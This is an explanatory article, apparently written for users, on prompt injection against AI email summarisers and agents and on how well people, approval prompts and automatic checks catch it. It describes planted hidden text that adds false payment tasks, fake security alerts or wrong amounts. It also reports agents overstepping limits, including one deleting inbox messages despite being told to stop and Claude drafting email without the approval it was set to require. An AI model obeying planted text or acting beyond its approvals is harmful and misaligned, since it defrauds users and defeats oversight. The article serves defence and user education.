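An attacker who emails 100,000 people can succeed if some recipients' assistants repeat a false sentence and those recipients act on it, even if no assistant sends a file or makes a payment. Limiting the assistant's permissions doesn't stop this. Users can protect themselves only by doubting the assistant's answer, and they have to know when to doubt it.

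### What planted text can do to a summary

Suppose a bookkeeper starts the day by asking an assistant to summarise the overnight mail and list what needs doing. Planted text in one email can corrupt the answer in several ways:

- The list contains an urgent task that nobody at the company asked for.
- The summary describes a fraudulent message as genuine or important.
- A deadline, a warning or a whole message is missing.
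- In a comparison of five quotations, one looks better than it is or a rival looks worse.

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports real examples that the email security company Barracuda described in October 2026. One invoice email contained hidden instructions for the summarising AI to add a false priority action to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who worked through the list of actions could then send the next payment to the attacker. The assistant wouldn't need access to the payment system, because the employee already has it.

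Barracuda also analysed a campaign in which each email targeted both the reader and the assistant. The email carried a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message, and opening it would lead to stolen logins or malware. Hidden text in the email could make the assistant present it as legitimate or urgent. A person who had sensibly ignored the email in the inbox might then see it again in the summary, as a recommendation from a tool they trust (Arntz, 2026, *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*).

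Another of Barracuda's examples was a résumé with a hidden instruction for a screening tool to rate the candidate 10 out of 10. The hidden skill lists in the hireEZ résumés serve the same purpose but contain no instructions. A preference planted in the assistant's memory can also bias a ranking, even if none of the pages being compared contains an injection.

Barracuda, which sells email protection, didn't say how widespread the campaign was. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a second campaign, which Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The attackers sent false invoices for around $88,000, mostly to financial controllers, with invisible text aimed at email agents. ReversingLabs reported that in September, Steve Wilson of the OWASP GenAI Security Project, which publishes a list of the main security risks in AI applications, had seen signs that attackers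 were experimenting but no evidence of routine, large-scale use in email. The two later reports don't contradict him, since neither gives a number of victims.

### False security alerts in Gemini and Copilot

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes the best-known early case, from July 2025, which a researcher reported to 0DIN, Mozilla's reward programme for finding security problems in AI. The researcher put invisible text in an email. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini added a warning to the summary that the recipient's Gmail password had been compromised, with a phone number to call. The email needed no link or attachment, so a spam filter had little to detect. Google said it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of real attacks of this kind, according to TechBriefly's *how hackers can weaponize geminis summary feature* (2025).

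The security company Permiso got a similar result from Microsoft Copilot in early 2026. Its *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* compares three places where a user can ask for a summary: a button in Outlook, a chat pane beside the message, and Copilot in Teams. When the planted instruction was obvious, Copilot refused to summarise the email. When Permiso surrounded it with more ordinary text, the Outlook button behaved unpredictably and the chat pane usually ignored the instruction or refused. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to write a normal summary and add the attacker's text at the end.

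In Permiso's demonstration, the added text was an "Action Required" notice about an unrecognised sign-in, with a link. Permiso also saw Copilot put material from recent Teams messages into such a link, so clicking it could have sent that material to an attacker. Permiso gave no success rates. Microsoft finished rolling out a fix on March 11, 2026.

*Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Andi Ahmeti, who found the flaw, thought the most interesting result was how much more convincing the planted text became inside the assistant's own interface. This is plausible, because people have had far longer to learn to distrust emails than summaries, but Permiso didn't test the effect on users.

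False security alerts are among the easier summary manipulations to guard against. Figueroa recommends teaching users that a summary is not an authoritative security alert. A user who sees an alert in a summary can ignore its link and phone number, open the account in the usual way and look for a warning there. A changed date or amount is harder to catch because it looks like any other part of the summary.

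### Why careful reading doesn't expose it

In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney describes a test that the security company Forcepoint ran in 2026. He prepared two versions of an email that looked almost identical in Outlook. Both displayed 537 characters, but one also contained 472 hidden characters. He decided in advance what to look for, then had a simple summariser running Claude Haiku 4.5 summarise each version ten times.

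| Content of the summary | Ordinary email | Email with hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| False amount of €46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False date and time | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Name of a person in the visible email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| True deadline of August 21 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The false amount was more than five times the real one. None of the ten corrupted summaries mentioned that the email contained conflicting information.

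The perfect score is weak evidence about commercial products. Gibney used one email and one model, with the model's randomness set to zero, so the ten runs were close to a single run repeated. His summariser also had no safeguards, which he describes in his own article as the most vulnerable way to build such a system. ReversingLabs nevertheless reports him as saying the test proves the attack works reliably in production. The test is more useful for showing what a user sees when an attack works.

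A user could discover the false amount by opening the email. The planted text is invisible, so the screen shows only the true amount, which contradicts the summary. The missing deadline is harder to discover because nothing in the summary suggests that there was one. Summaries are also supposed to leave things out, so an omission isn't suspicious in itself.

Checking a summary for omissions means reading everything it summarizes. If twelve emails take fifteen minutes to read and their summary takes one, a full check takes sixteen minutes, so the user would have been better off without the summary. Most people will therefore check only part of the summary, or none of it.

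Reading the email more closely wouldn't reveal the instruction either. The only visible trace in Gibney's test was extra space before the sign-off, and he notes that an attacker could easily remove it. Arntz concludes that asking people to look more carefully can't solve the problem and that part of the defence has to be in the tools. Wilson points out that software can look for text that a human reader can't see, which is easier than recognising a malicious instruction.

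### How often people notice

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about users. The researchers built HAT-Lab, a set of realistic work tasks in which a person gets help from an AI agent that an attacker has already corrupted. They recruited 303 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and did not tell them beforehand that the study was about attacks. About half the participants used AI every day, and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs.

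Each person did three of these nine tasks:

| Task | What the corrupted agent did |
|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Inserted an odd spelling |
| Choose among job candidates | Exaggerated one candidate's qualifications |
| Write a medical report | Gave a patient a falsely high depression score |
| Assess a candidate's code | Misjudged its quality |
| Answer a question from the web | Stopped searching and invented its sources |
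| Choose a software package | Recommended a malicious one |
| Book a health appointment and a flight | Put health details in the flight booking |
| Reply to emails | Sent personal data to an attacker and deleted the evidence |
| Compare taxi fares | Added $10 to a competitor's fare |

The first five attacks used text planted in the material the agent read. The next three corrupted the agent's memory or stored information, and the last used a false description of one of its tools. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an old model on which these attacks worked 98.9% of the time in preliminary tests. The model's age matters little here, because the experiment measured what people notice once an attack has worked.

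Each person saw one of three kinds of warning. The basic kind was a single message at the start, which only 24% of people noticed. The second was a small reminder with every answer. The third was an alert that appeared when the agent's output was suspicious and stopped the work until the person acknowledged it. For each task, the researchers asked whether the person had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

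| Warning | Noticed something | Group size in the text | Group size in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% | 101 | 183 |
| Reminder with every answer | 20.0% | 103 | 60 |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 99 | 60 |

Far fewer could explain what was wrong. With the basic notice, 2.7% identified the attack correctly, and with the interrupting alert, apparently 17.2% did.

The paper gives two sets of group sizes, and they can't both be right. Its overall rate of noticing, 14.1%, shows which set the researchers probably used:

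(183 × 8.6% + 60 × 20.0% + 60 × 25.0%) / 303 ≈ 14.1%

The group sizes in the text would give 17.8%. If the groups really had 183, 60 and 60 people, they weren't balanced as the text describes, and they may have differed in other ways. With the smaller groups, the gap between 20% and 25% could also easily be chance, so the study doesn't show that interrupting people works better than reminding them.

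It is also unclear what the percentages count. Li and colleagues describe 8.6% as a share of participants, but also report that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed an attack. The numbers fit together better if the percentages are shares of tasks, since each person had three chances to notice something. Either way, participants missed most attacks, even when an alert appeared at the right moment.

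The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others. The share who noticed something rose from 6.3% to 40% for the cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for the web search, but only from 7.9% to 15% for the fares and from 9.3% to 15% for the emails. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking, since anyone can spot an odd spelling at a glance, but confirming a fare or the origin of an email takes more work. This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. With 60 people split among three sets of tasks, each of these groups probably had about 20 people, so 15% would be three of them.

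A general intention to be careful didn't seem to help much. Before the tasks, people rated how often they double-checked AI output. Those who reported frequent checking noticed something 8.26% of the time, compared with 8.22% for the others. In another comparison in the paper, people who noticed an attack had given slightly higher ratings, so a small effect is possible. One student described checking the first few results and trusting the rest once those matched.

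People who distrusted the agent during a task noticed something 23.19% of the time, compared with 7.02% for those who trusted it. However, the researchers seem to have asked about trust after people had seen the output. Spotting a problem would naturally lower someone's trust, so the distrust may have been a result of noticing, which weakens these figures as an argument for scepticism.

Warnings can also backfire. Some people who missed the attack said they felt safer because of the alerts, which they took as a sign that the system was monitoring for problems.

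### Mistakes that nobody planted

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied a related problem without an attacker. They asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made it fail the automatic checks, and in two it had a defect that the checks missed. They told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

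The participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for the defects they missed as for those they caught, so their confidence was little indication of whether they were right.

These were ordinary programming errors, so the results don't measure how well people detect deception. An attacker can choose a falsehood that a particular reader is unlikely to question, which may make it harder to find. But a corrupted summary, like a silent defect, looks finished and gives no sign that anything is wrong.

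Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when people caught the silent defect, compared with 5.8 minutes when they missed it. People spent some of the extra five minutes fixing the code, so checking accounts for only part of the difference. Checking still takes long enough to explain why people don't examine everything.

A visible failure made people more careful, though apparently not for long. They caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when there was a correct task in between. The tasks differed in difficulty and the numbers are small, but someone who catches one false summary may not stay alert to the next.

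The two studies found different effects of expertise. Advanced programmers resolved 57.1% of the silent defects and beginners 16.7%, but these groups had only seven and six people. In HAT-Lab, technical experts noticed slightly fewer attacks than other people, 6.8% against 9.6% with the basic notice. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox", but the difference is small enough to be chance. Knowing a subject probably helps people catch errors within it, as in the programming tasks, but experts still have reason to check.

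### Which checks are worth the time

Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked more when a task was important. This is a sensible habit, and simple arithmetic shows how far to take it. Let p be the chance that a claim in the summary is false, d the chance that a check would reveal this, L the loss from acting on the claim, and c the cost of the check. The check is worth making if

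p × d × L > c

Suppose a phone call takes two minutes of a user's time, valued at $30 an hour, and would always reveal a fraud. Then c is $1 and d is 1. The call is worth making for an $88,000 invoice if the chance of fraud is above 1 in 88,000, and for a $20 purchase if it is above 1 in 20. Nobody knows p for a particular email, but for large payments the threshold is so low that the user doesn't need to know it.

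A user should therefore open the original before acting on anything in a summary that involves money, passwords or contact details. Contact details matter because a false phone number or address can misdirect the user's next steps, including any attempt to check the summary. The same applies to anything hard to undo, such as signing a lease or rejecting a job applicant.

Opening the original works well against the planted payment task that Barracuda found. The hidden block contained an instruction for the AI to add the task, but a person who opens the invoice sees no such request. It's better to search the message for the specific claim, such as the new account number, than to reread it for a general impression. The search takes seconds and doesn't depend on spotting anything suspicious.

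Checking the original email protects users less when the visible message is itself a fraud. The $88,000 invoices that Sublime Security saw came with false reply chains and the names of company founders or chief executives. A user who compared the summary with the email would find that they matched. In Barracuda's two-target campaign, opening the email would also put the user one click from the dangerous attachment, so checking the original should mean reading the message without opening its attachments or links.

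Such cases need confirmation through a separate channel. For a change of bank details, the user can call the supplier on a number from the contract or their own older records, but not one from the email or the summary, since the attacker may have supplied both. According to Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox*, Australia's cyber security agency notes that criminals often target small businesses because their payment approvals and account changes rely on trust and email instead of independent verification. This precaution predates AI assistants and works whether or not the email contains an injected instruction.

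Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to suppliers' details. This only helps if the person looks at something other than the assistant's summary. A manager who approves a change because the assistant listed it as urgent has not independently checked the request.

When an assistant recommends one option, checking only that option can miss the manipulation. In HAT-Lab's taxi task, the agent gave the correct fare for the company it favoured and added $10 to the competitor's, so a user who checked only the recommended company would have found nothing wrong. Checking the top two choices at their own sources takes about twice as long but would have exposed the false fare. A recruiter can likewise reread a few randomly chosen rejected résumés, since nobody would otherwise look again at candidates ranked unfairly low.

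Users can make these checks easier by asking the assistant to link each claim to the message or page it came from. They still have to open the link, because the citation is part of the answer and can also be false. In HAT-Lab's web search task, the planted text made the agent invent citations, which made its answer look better supported.

Omissions are the hardest corruption to spot-check for, because the user doesn't know where to look. Users can partly solve this by deciding in advance which senders matter most, such as a bank, a landlord or a court, and reading their messages in full. An ordinary mailbox rule can collect these messages in a folder by sender address. The rule doesn't use a language model, so hidden text in another email can't make it leave a message out. It won't catch important messages from senders the user didn't expect.

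A summary is usually good enough for a newsletter or a long discussion about lunch. An attacker could corrupt that summary too, but the user would lose little by believing it.

### Asking a second assistant

Pasting a suspicious email into a second assistant and comparing the answers may not reveal a false summary, because the second assistant can make the same mistake if it receives the same hidden text. Before their experiment, Li and colleagues tried their nine attacks on six models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The attacks succeeded 93.3% of the time on the most resistant model and 98.9% on the least. Newer models resist better than these, but attacks also carried over between models in the public competition described earlier.

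Suppose two assistants each have a 10% chance of repeating a planted falsehood. If their failures were independent, both would repeat it 1% of the time. But the same text causes both failures, and wording that fools one model is more likely than average to fool another. The true figure is therefore between 1% and 10%, and a user can't know where in that range it falls.

Disagreement between two assistants is more informative than agreement. In Permiso's tests, even different versions of Copilot could respond differently to the same kind of email, with one refusing and another adding a false alert. If only one assistant reports an urgent payment, the user has a good reason to open the email, but matching reports from both are not independent evidence that the payment is real.

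Attackers already try to fool AI systems that check email. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* covers research by Sublime Security on phishing emails with text meant to make AI filters classify them as safe. When a user asks an assistant about a suspicious email, the assistant does much the same job as these filters, and the sender may have included text to fool it too.

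Asking the first assistant whether it is sure is an even weaker check, because the planted text is still in its context when it answers. That text may include an instruction to hide the original facts, as Gibney's did. A second assistant also gives the attacker another target, especially if it has its own connectors or memory.

A second assistant is more useful if it works from a different source. For example, a user can ask it to find a hotel's price on the hotel's own website, without giving it the page the first assistant read. Text planted on that page can't affect the second answer, although the second assistant may find other pages written by strangers.

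## Approving and watching the agent's actions

An agent can make a payment or send a file itself, whereas a false summary does harm only if someone acts on it. Many agents therefore pause before certain actions and show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse each one. Refusing stops the attack at its last step, even if the model has followed the planted text completely.

The software around the model has to enforce the pause for approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction only added text to the agent's context, whereas a real approval prompt blocks the action until the user answers.

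### What a prompt leaves out

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is the right recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the user clicks "Allow", and the agent sends the auditor the rows the user wanted to hold back.

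The example comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). To judge the request, the user would need to know what they originally allowed, exactly what the agent is about to send, and which earlier steps produced it, but a typical approval prompt shows little more than the action.

To find out how much the missing information matters, the team gave each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

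| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, plus one statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

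Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance, because each group had only 20 people. Even with the fullest prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, and they took about twice as long as with the shortest prompt.

Approval prompts for computer commands can be even harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reported problems partly to weak user review. In 31 of these, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Browser prompts can also omit what an action will do. When the planted product review misled Claude in Chrome, the extension asked for confirmation without identifying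 the button it was about to click.

In July 2026 OpenAI advised users of its cloud browser to check the website and recipient, the item or booking, any price or account change, and the action itself before confirming. These checks would catch a payment to a stranger but would probably miss the invoice request. For anything with an attachment, the user should also open the file and compare it with the original request. Asking the agent what the file contains is a much weaker check, because the agent may still be following the attacker's instructions. If the user can't inspect what the agent is about to send, they can refuse and send it themselves.

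Agents take some actions without asking for approval. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set Claude's email tool to "Needs approval", but Claude still created a draft without asking and said it had inferred permission from their request. ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked before every action that had a permission setting, but its agent mode opened Gmail in a remote browser without asking. Users can find out when their own assistant asks by trying a harmless action first.

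### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026 Anthropic published a controlled test of whether people catch a dangerous request among these prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

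The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The other two numbers in this table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
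| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 |

A person reviewing everything the check had allowed would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. To see what this means for prompt injection, let p be the chance that an agent tries to carry out a planted instruction, and c the share of such actions that the reviewer catches. The chance that the attack succeeds is then

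p × (1 − c)

If p is 1%, the result is 0.86% with human review, 0.11% with the automatic check and 0.10% with both. This assumes that reviewers catch injected actions as often as they caught the commands in the test, which nobody has shown.

People also did worse in longer sessions. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to each request as the requests pile up. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have worked faster or less carefully from the start.

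Anthropic sells the automatic check as part of Claude Code, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no files or customers to lose, so they may have read less carefully than someone guarding their own work. In other ways the test was easier than real life, because the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what any particular user would catch, but it is strong evidence that showing people a prompt doesn't guarantee they will read it.

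### A game with far more threats

People did much better in a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Over more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about one threat in three, compared with 86.4% in Anthropic's test.

The most likely reason is how often the threats appeared. About 34% of the commands in the game were dangerous, and the players knew they were looking for danger. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session, while working on something else. Real work is more like the testers' session, though threats are usually even rarer. Someone who reads hundreds of harmless prompts learns that reading them is almost always a waste of time.

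Players also blocked safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Nearly half refused a routine command that deletes old build files, while 7% approved everything.

Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35.0% of those that went beyond the task, for instance by reading stored passwords. The most frequently missed command looked like an ordinary project script, and 64.7% approved it even though the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside server. The miss rate was 52.5% across three threats disguised by familiar script names, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code. More information on the screen helped Hossain's volunteers, but it evidently doesn't help people who are too rushed to read it.

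### Watching the agent work

A user who watches the agent can see the steps that lead up to a request. OpenAI's earlier browsing agents had a feature for this called *Watch Mode*. According to OpenAI, when the agent was on a sensitive site, ChatGPT alerted the user and paused whenever that browser tab wasn't active. This kept the page on the screen while the agent worked, but it couldn't ensure that the user was paying attention or would recognise a wrong step.

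The agents that had Watch Mode are no longer available. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* page directs users to ChatGPT Work, and Atlas stopped working in August 2026. By contrast, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT Work's cloud browser can keep working after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone, pausing when it needs information, a login or confirmation of an action that would be hard to undo.

Users can still follow the agent's progress and take over the browser. But MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that in Safari on a Mac, the screen sometimes froze when the agent asked the reviewer to take over.

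An experiment with 22 people suggests how much watching an agent can help. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. These designs aren't prompt injections, but they are also meant to make an agent act against its user's interests. Each person used eight of the sites alone. On the other eight, they watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the task, and could stop it or let it continue. The team didn't tell them the study was about manipulation.

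Tang and colleagues count 14 of the 16 sites as improvements over working alone, but in their figures, people avoided the manipulation more often on ten sites, equally often on four and less often on two. The avoidance rate rose from 33.3% to 80.0% for pre-ticked boxes and fell from 40.0% to 25.0% for a site that made registration look compulsory when it wasn't. Each of these percentages comes from about 11 people, so individual results are unreliable.

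In an earlier phase without people, Operator had avoided the manipulation on 11 of the sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. People watching it did worst on those same five sites, with avoidance rates from 25.0% to 81.8%, compared with at least 90.9% on each of the others.

Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing nothing manipulative on 66% of the sites when they supervised the agent, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen and missed the rest of the page. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the page, and the display sometimes changed too fast for them to follow. Much of the improvement came from people stopping the task whenever the agent did something unexpected, even if they couldn't say what was wrong, so users can copy this habit without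 becoming experts in attacks.

| Test | Who took part | What they judged | How often something was wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Commands during a coding session | Once per session | Caught 13.6% |
| scalex.dev | Players in over 40,000 runs | Commands against the clock | About 34% of commands | Caught about two thirds |
| Tang and colleagues | 22 people | A recording of an agent on a website | On every site | Avoided 25–100%, depending on the site |

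The results can't be ranked because Tang's participants could avoid a manipulation without noticing it, while Anthropic's testers had to refuse one particular command. But Anthropic's low figure fits the HAT-Lab experiment, where people who didn't expect an attack also missed most of what a corrupted agent did.

### Why people reject plans but not prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, so they evidently do use their judgement when reviewing a plan.

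A plan appears once, before the work starts, and describes the work in terms of what the user wants, whereas a permission prompt interrupts the work for approval of one technical step. This suggests that agents should ask for fewer, more meaningful decisions. Users can get closer to this by asking for a plan that lists which accounts the agent will open, what it will send and to whom. If the plan for the invoices includes "send totals to the auditor", the user can check the final email against it.

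The 39% doesn't show that people are good at catching dangerous plans. Users may reject a plan because it is clumsy or because they have changed their minds, and Anthropic didn't report the reasons. The agent also writes its plan before it has read most of the outside material, so a page it reads later can misdirect it even if the user approved a harmless plan. Approving the plan gives no protection unless something makes the agent follow it.

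Reducing the number of approval prompts isn't enough by itself. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested, even though no attacker was involved. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second left this to an automatic reviewer, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

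The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but users who set them blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than users who decided on each action individually. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, users had approved 133 when asked. A "never" rule for something the agent has no reason to do, such as deleting emails, would have blocked it without asking the user.

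Many users instead give blanket permission. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a lasting preference. If a user clicks "don't ask again" out of impatience, an attacker can use that permission months later.

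OpenAI offers similar choices for apps connected to ChatGPT, including "Allow once", "Allow low-risk actions" and, for some personal accounts, "Always allow". For an app that can send messages or change files, "Allow once" lets the user decide each time with little effort, provided the requests are rare enough for the user to read each one.

### Automatic checks become the default

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by no longer asking users to approve most actions. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on August 14, 2026. The change applied at first to individual and team plans, and did not affect users who had set a different default. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the next week on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

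Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes two safeguards. Auto mode scans incoming material and adds a warning to Claude's context if it finds what looks like a planted instruction. When Claude proposes an action that could do damage, a second model decides whether to allow it. That model sees the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not the outside material or Claude's explanations, so planted text can't reach it directly. If it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude goes back to asking the user.

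In the March tests, the check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A vague request such as "clean up" can be mistaken for consent to a deletion, which is another reason to word requests narrowly. The check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

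Later results were better. After two weeks of work with the safety company Apollo Research, the miss rate on its artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and in the separate Trajectory Labs evaluation no attack got past auto mode. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

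Yan's experiment gives a less one-sided comparison. The 35 people in the group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the 245 unwanted actions they faced. The reported differences imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60%, and the automatic reviewer about 54%. The gap between those two is small and could be due to chance. With only 18 prompts, these users had little time to grow tired, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted. Automatic checks probably have their largest advantage in long sessions where almost every action is harmless, which is how people use coding agents.

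Auto-review, OpenAI's similar check for Codex, is off until the user turns it on. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions by Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off area where the agent can do limited harm. Auto-review examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer route in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

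In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review denied 99.3% of actions caused by artificial injections meant to steal data or run hostile code. It denied 90.2% when the team included attacks meant to delete or alter data, though the team considered many of the missed cases too minor to block. The team says that testers misled the check and that users shouldn't treat it as a guarantee. The table shows the settings that OpenAI and Anthropic describe in their current guidance, including Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

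| Product | Who reviews actions | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Automatic check by default | Switch to Manual, which Anthropic suggests for sensitive work and unfamiliar code |
| Claude in Chrome | The user or an automatic check, depending on the mode | Choose manual approval, automatic approval or no approvals |
| Codex, and ChatGPT's desktop app for work on the user's computer | The user, when the agent wants to go outside its workspace | Turn on Auto-review in the settings |
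| ChatGPT cloud browser | The user, for actions that are hard to undo | Take over the browser; site permissions are a separate setting |

OpenAI recommends starting with "Ask for approval" for most tasks on the user's own computer, so the two companies now give different advice. They agree more closely about high-stakes tasks. When a task involves money, messages sent in the user's name or important files, Anthropic advises people using Claude in Chrome to watch closely or go back to manual approval. On some websites, every action requires approval whatever mode the user has chosen.

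That advice may still help, despite the finding that people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A person who approves three payments a week can take a minute to open each invoice and compare the account number with their own records, which is harder for someone who approves a hundred commands a day. Nobody seems to have measured how well people judge rare, important requests in their own work, so this argument is an inference from the causes of fatigue.

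Willison accepted that an automatic check is better than constantly asking people for approval, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test still got through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the results against prompt injection. He described a software package whose setup instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package. Running it looks like a normal part of the job, and Willison couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop that. He concluded that agents should run without access to data or tools that an attacker could use to cause harm.

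## Using the precautions together: protection, cost and responsibility

Willison recommends keeping an agent away from anything an attacker could use, but such an agent can't do much for its user. Most people will therefore combine several partial precautions. Planning a holiday is a good test of how well that works, because it involves private details, web pages with text written by strangers and, at the end, a payment.

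### A week in Italy

Suppose a man asks an assistant to plan a week in Italy for his family and book a hotel for up to $1,500. He has connected his mailbox, which contains the flight confirmation and scans of four passports. The assistant's browser is signed in to a booking site that has stored his card. *Agentic AI*, a 2026 podcast episode for consumers from Germany's federal cyber security office (BSI), uses almost the same task to show what agents can do.

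In this example, an attacker has planted text in a review of one hotel to make the assistant recommend the hotel, book its non-refundable rate and send out the passport scans. OpenAI describes this kind of attack on holiday research, in which an attacker uses a comment or review to make the assistant recommend the wrong listing or to steal the user's card details.

The table applies the precautions to this trip one at a time. The minutes are invented for illustration.

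| Precaution | Attack step it blocks | What still gets through | Time or function lost | What he must notice or remember |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research in a new chat without memory | Reaching old chats and notes; planting a new note | False recommendation; theft from a connected mailbox | 3 minutes to retype dates and preferences | Open the new chat before the assistant reads any hotel page |
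| Disconnect the mailbox and copy in the flight times | Reaching the passports | False recommendation; unwanted booking | 5 minutes; no automatic update if the flight changes | Disconnect it again after each use |
| Research in logged-out mode | Reaching the booking account; booking in his name | False recommendation; leak of anything he typed | 1 minute; no member prices | Check for logins left over from earlier tasks |
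| Ask only for a shortlist from named sites | Obeying, some of the time | False ranking within the shortlist | 2 minutes; fewer surprising finds | State the dates, budget and cancellation terms |
| Compare the top two hotels on their own websites | Going unnoticed | A better hotel that the answer left out | 10 minutes | Check the total price, address and cancellation terms |
| Read the approval prompt | Booking | Details the prompt omits; actions that trigger no prompt | 2 minutes | Compare it with his own notes, not with the summary |
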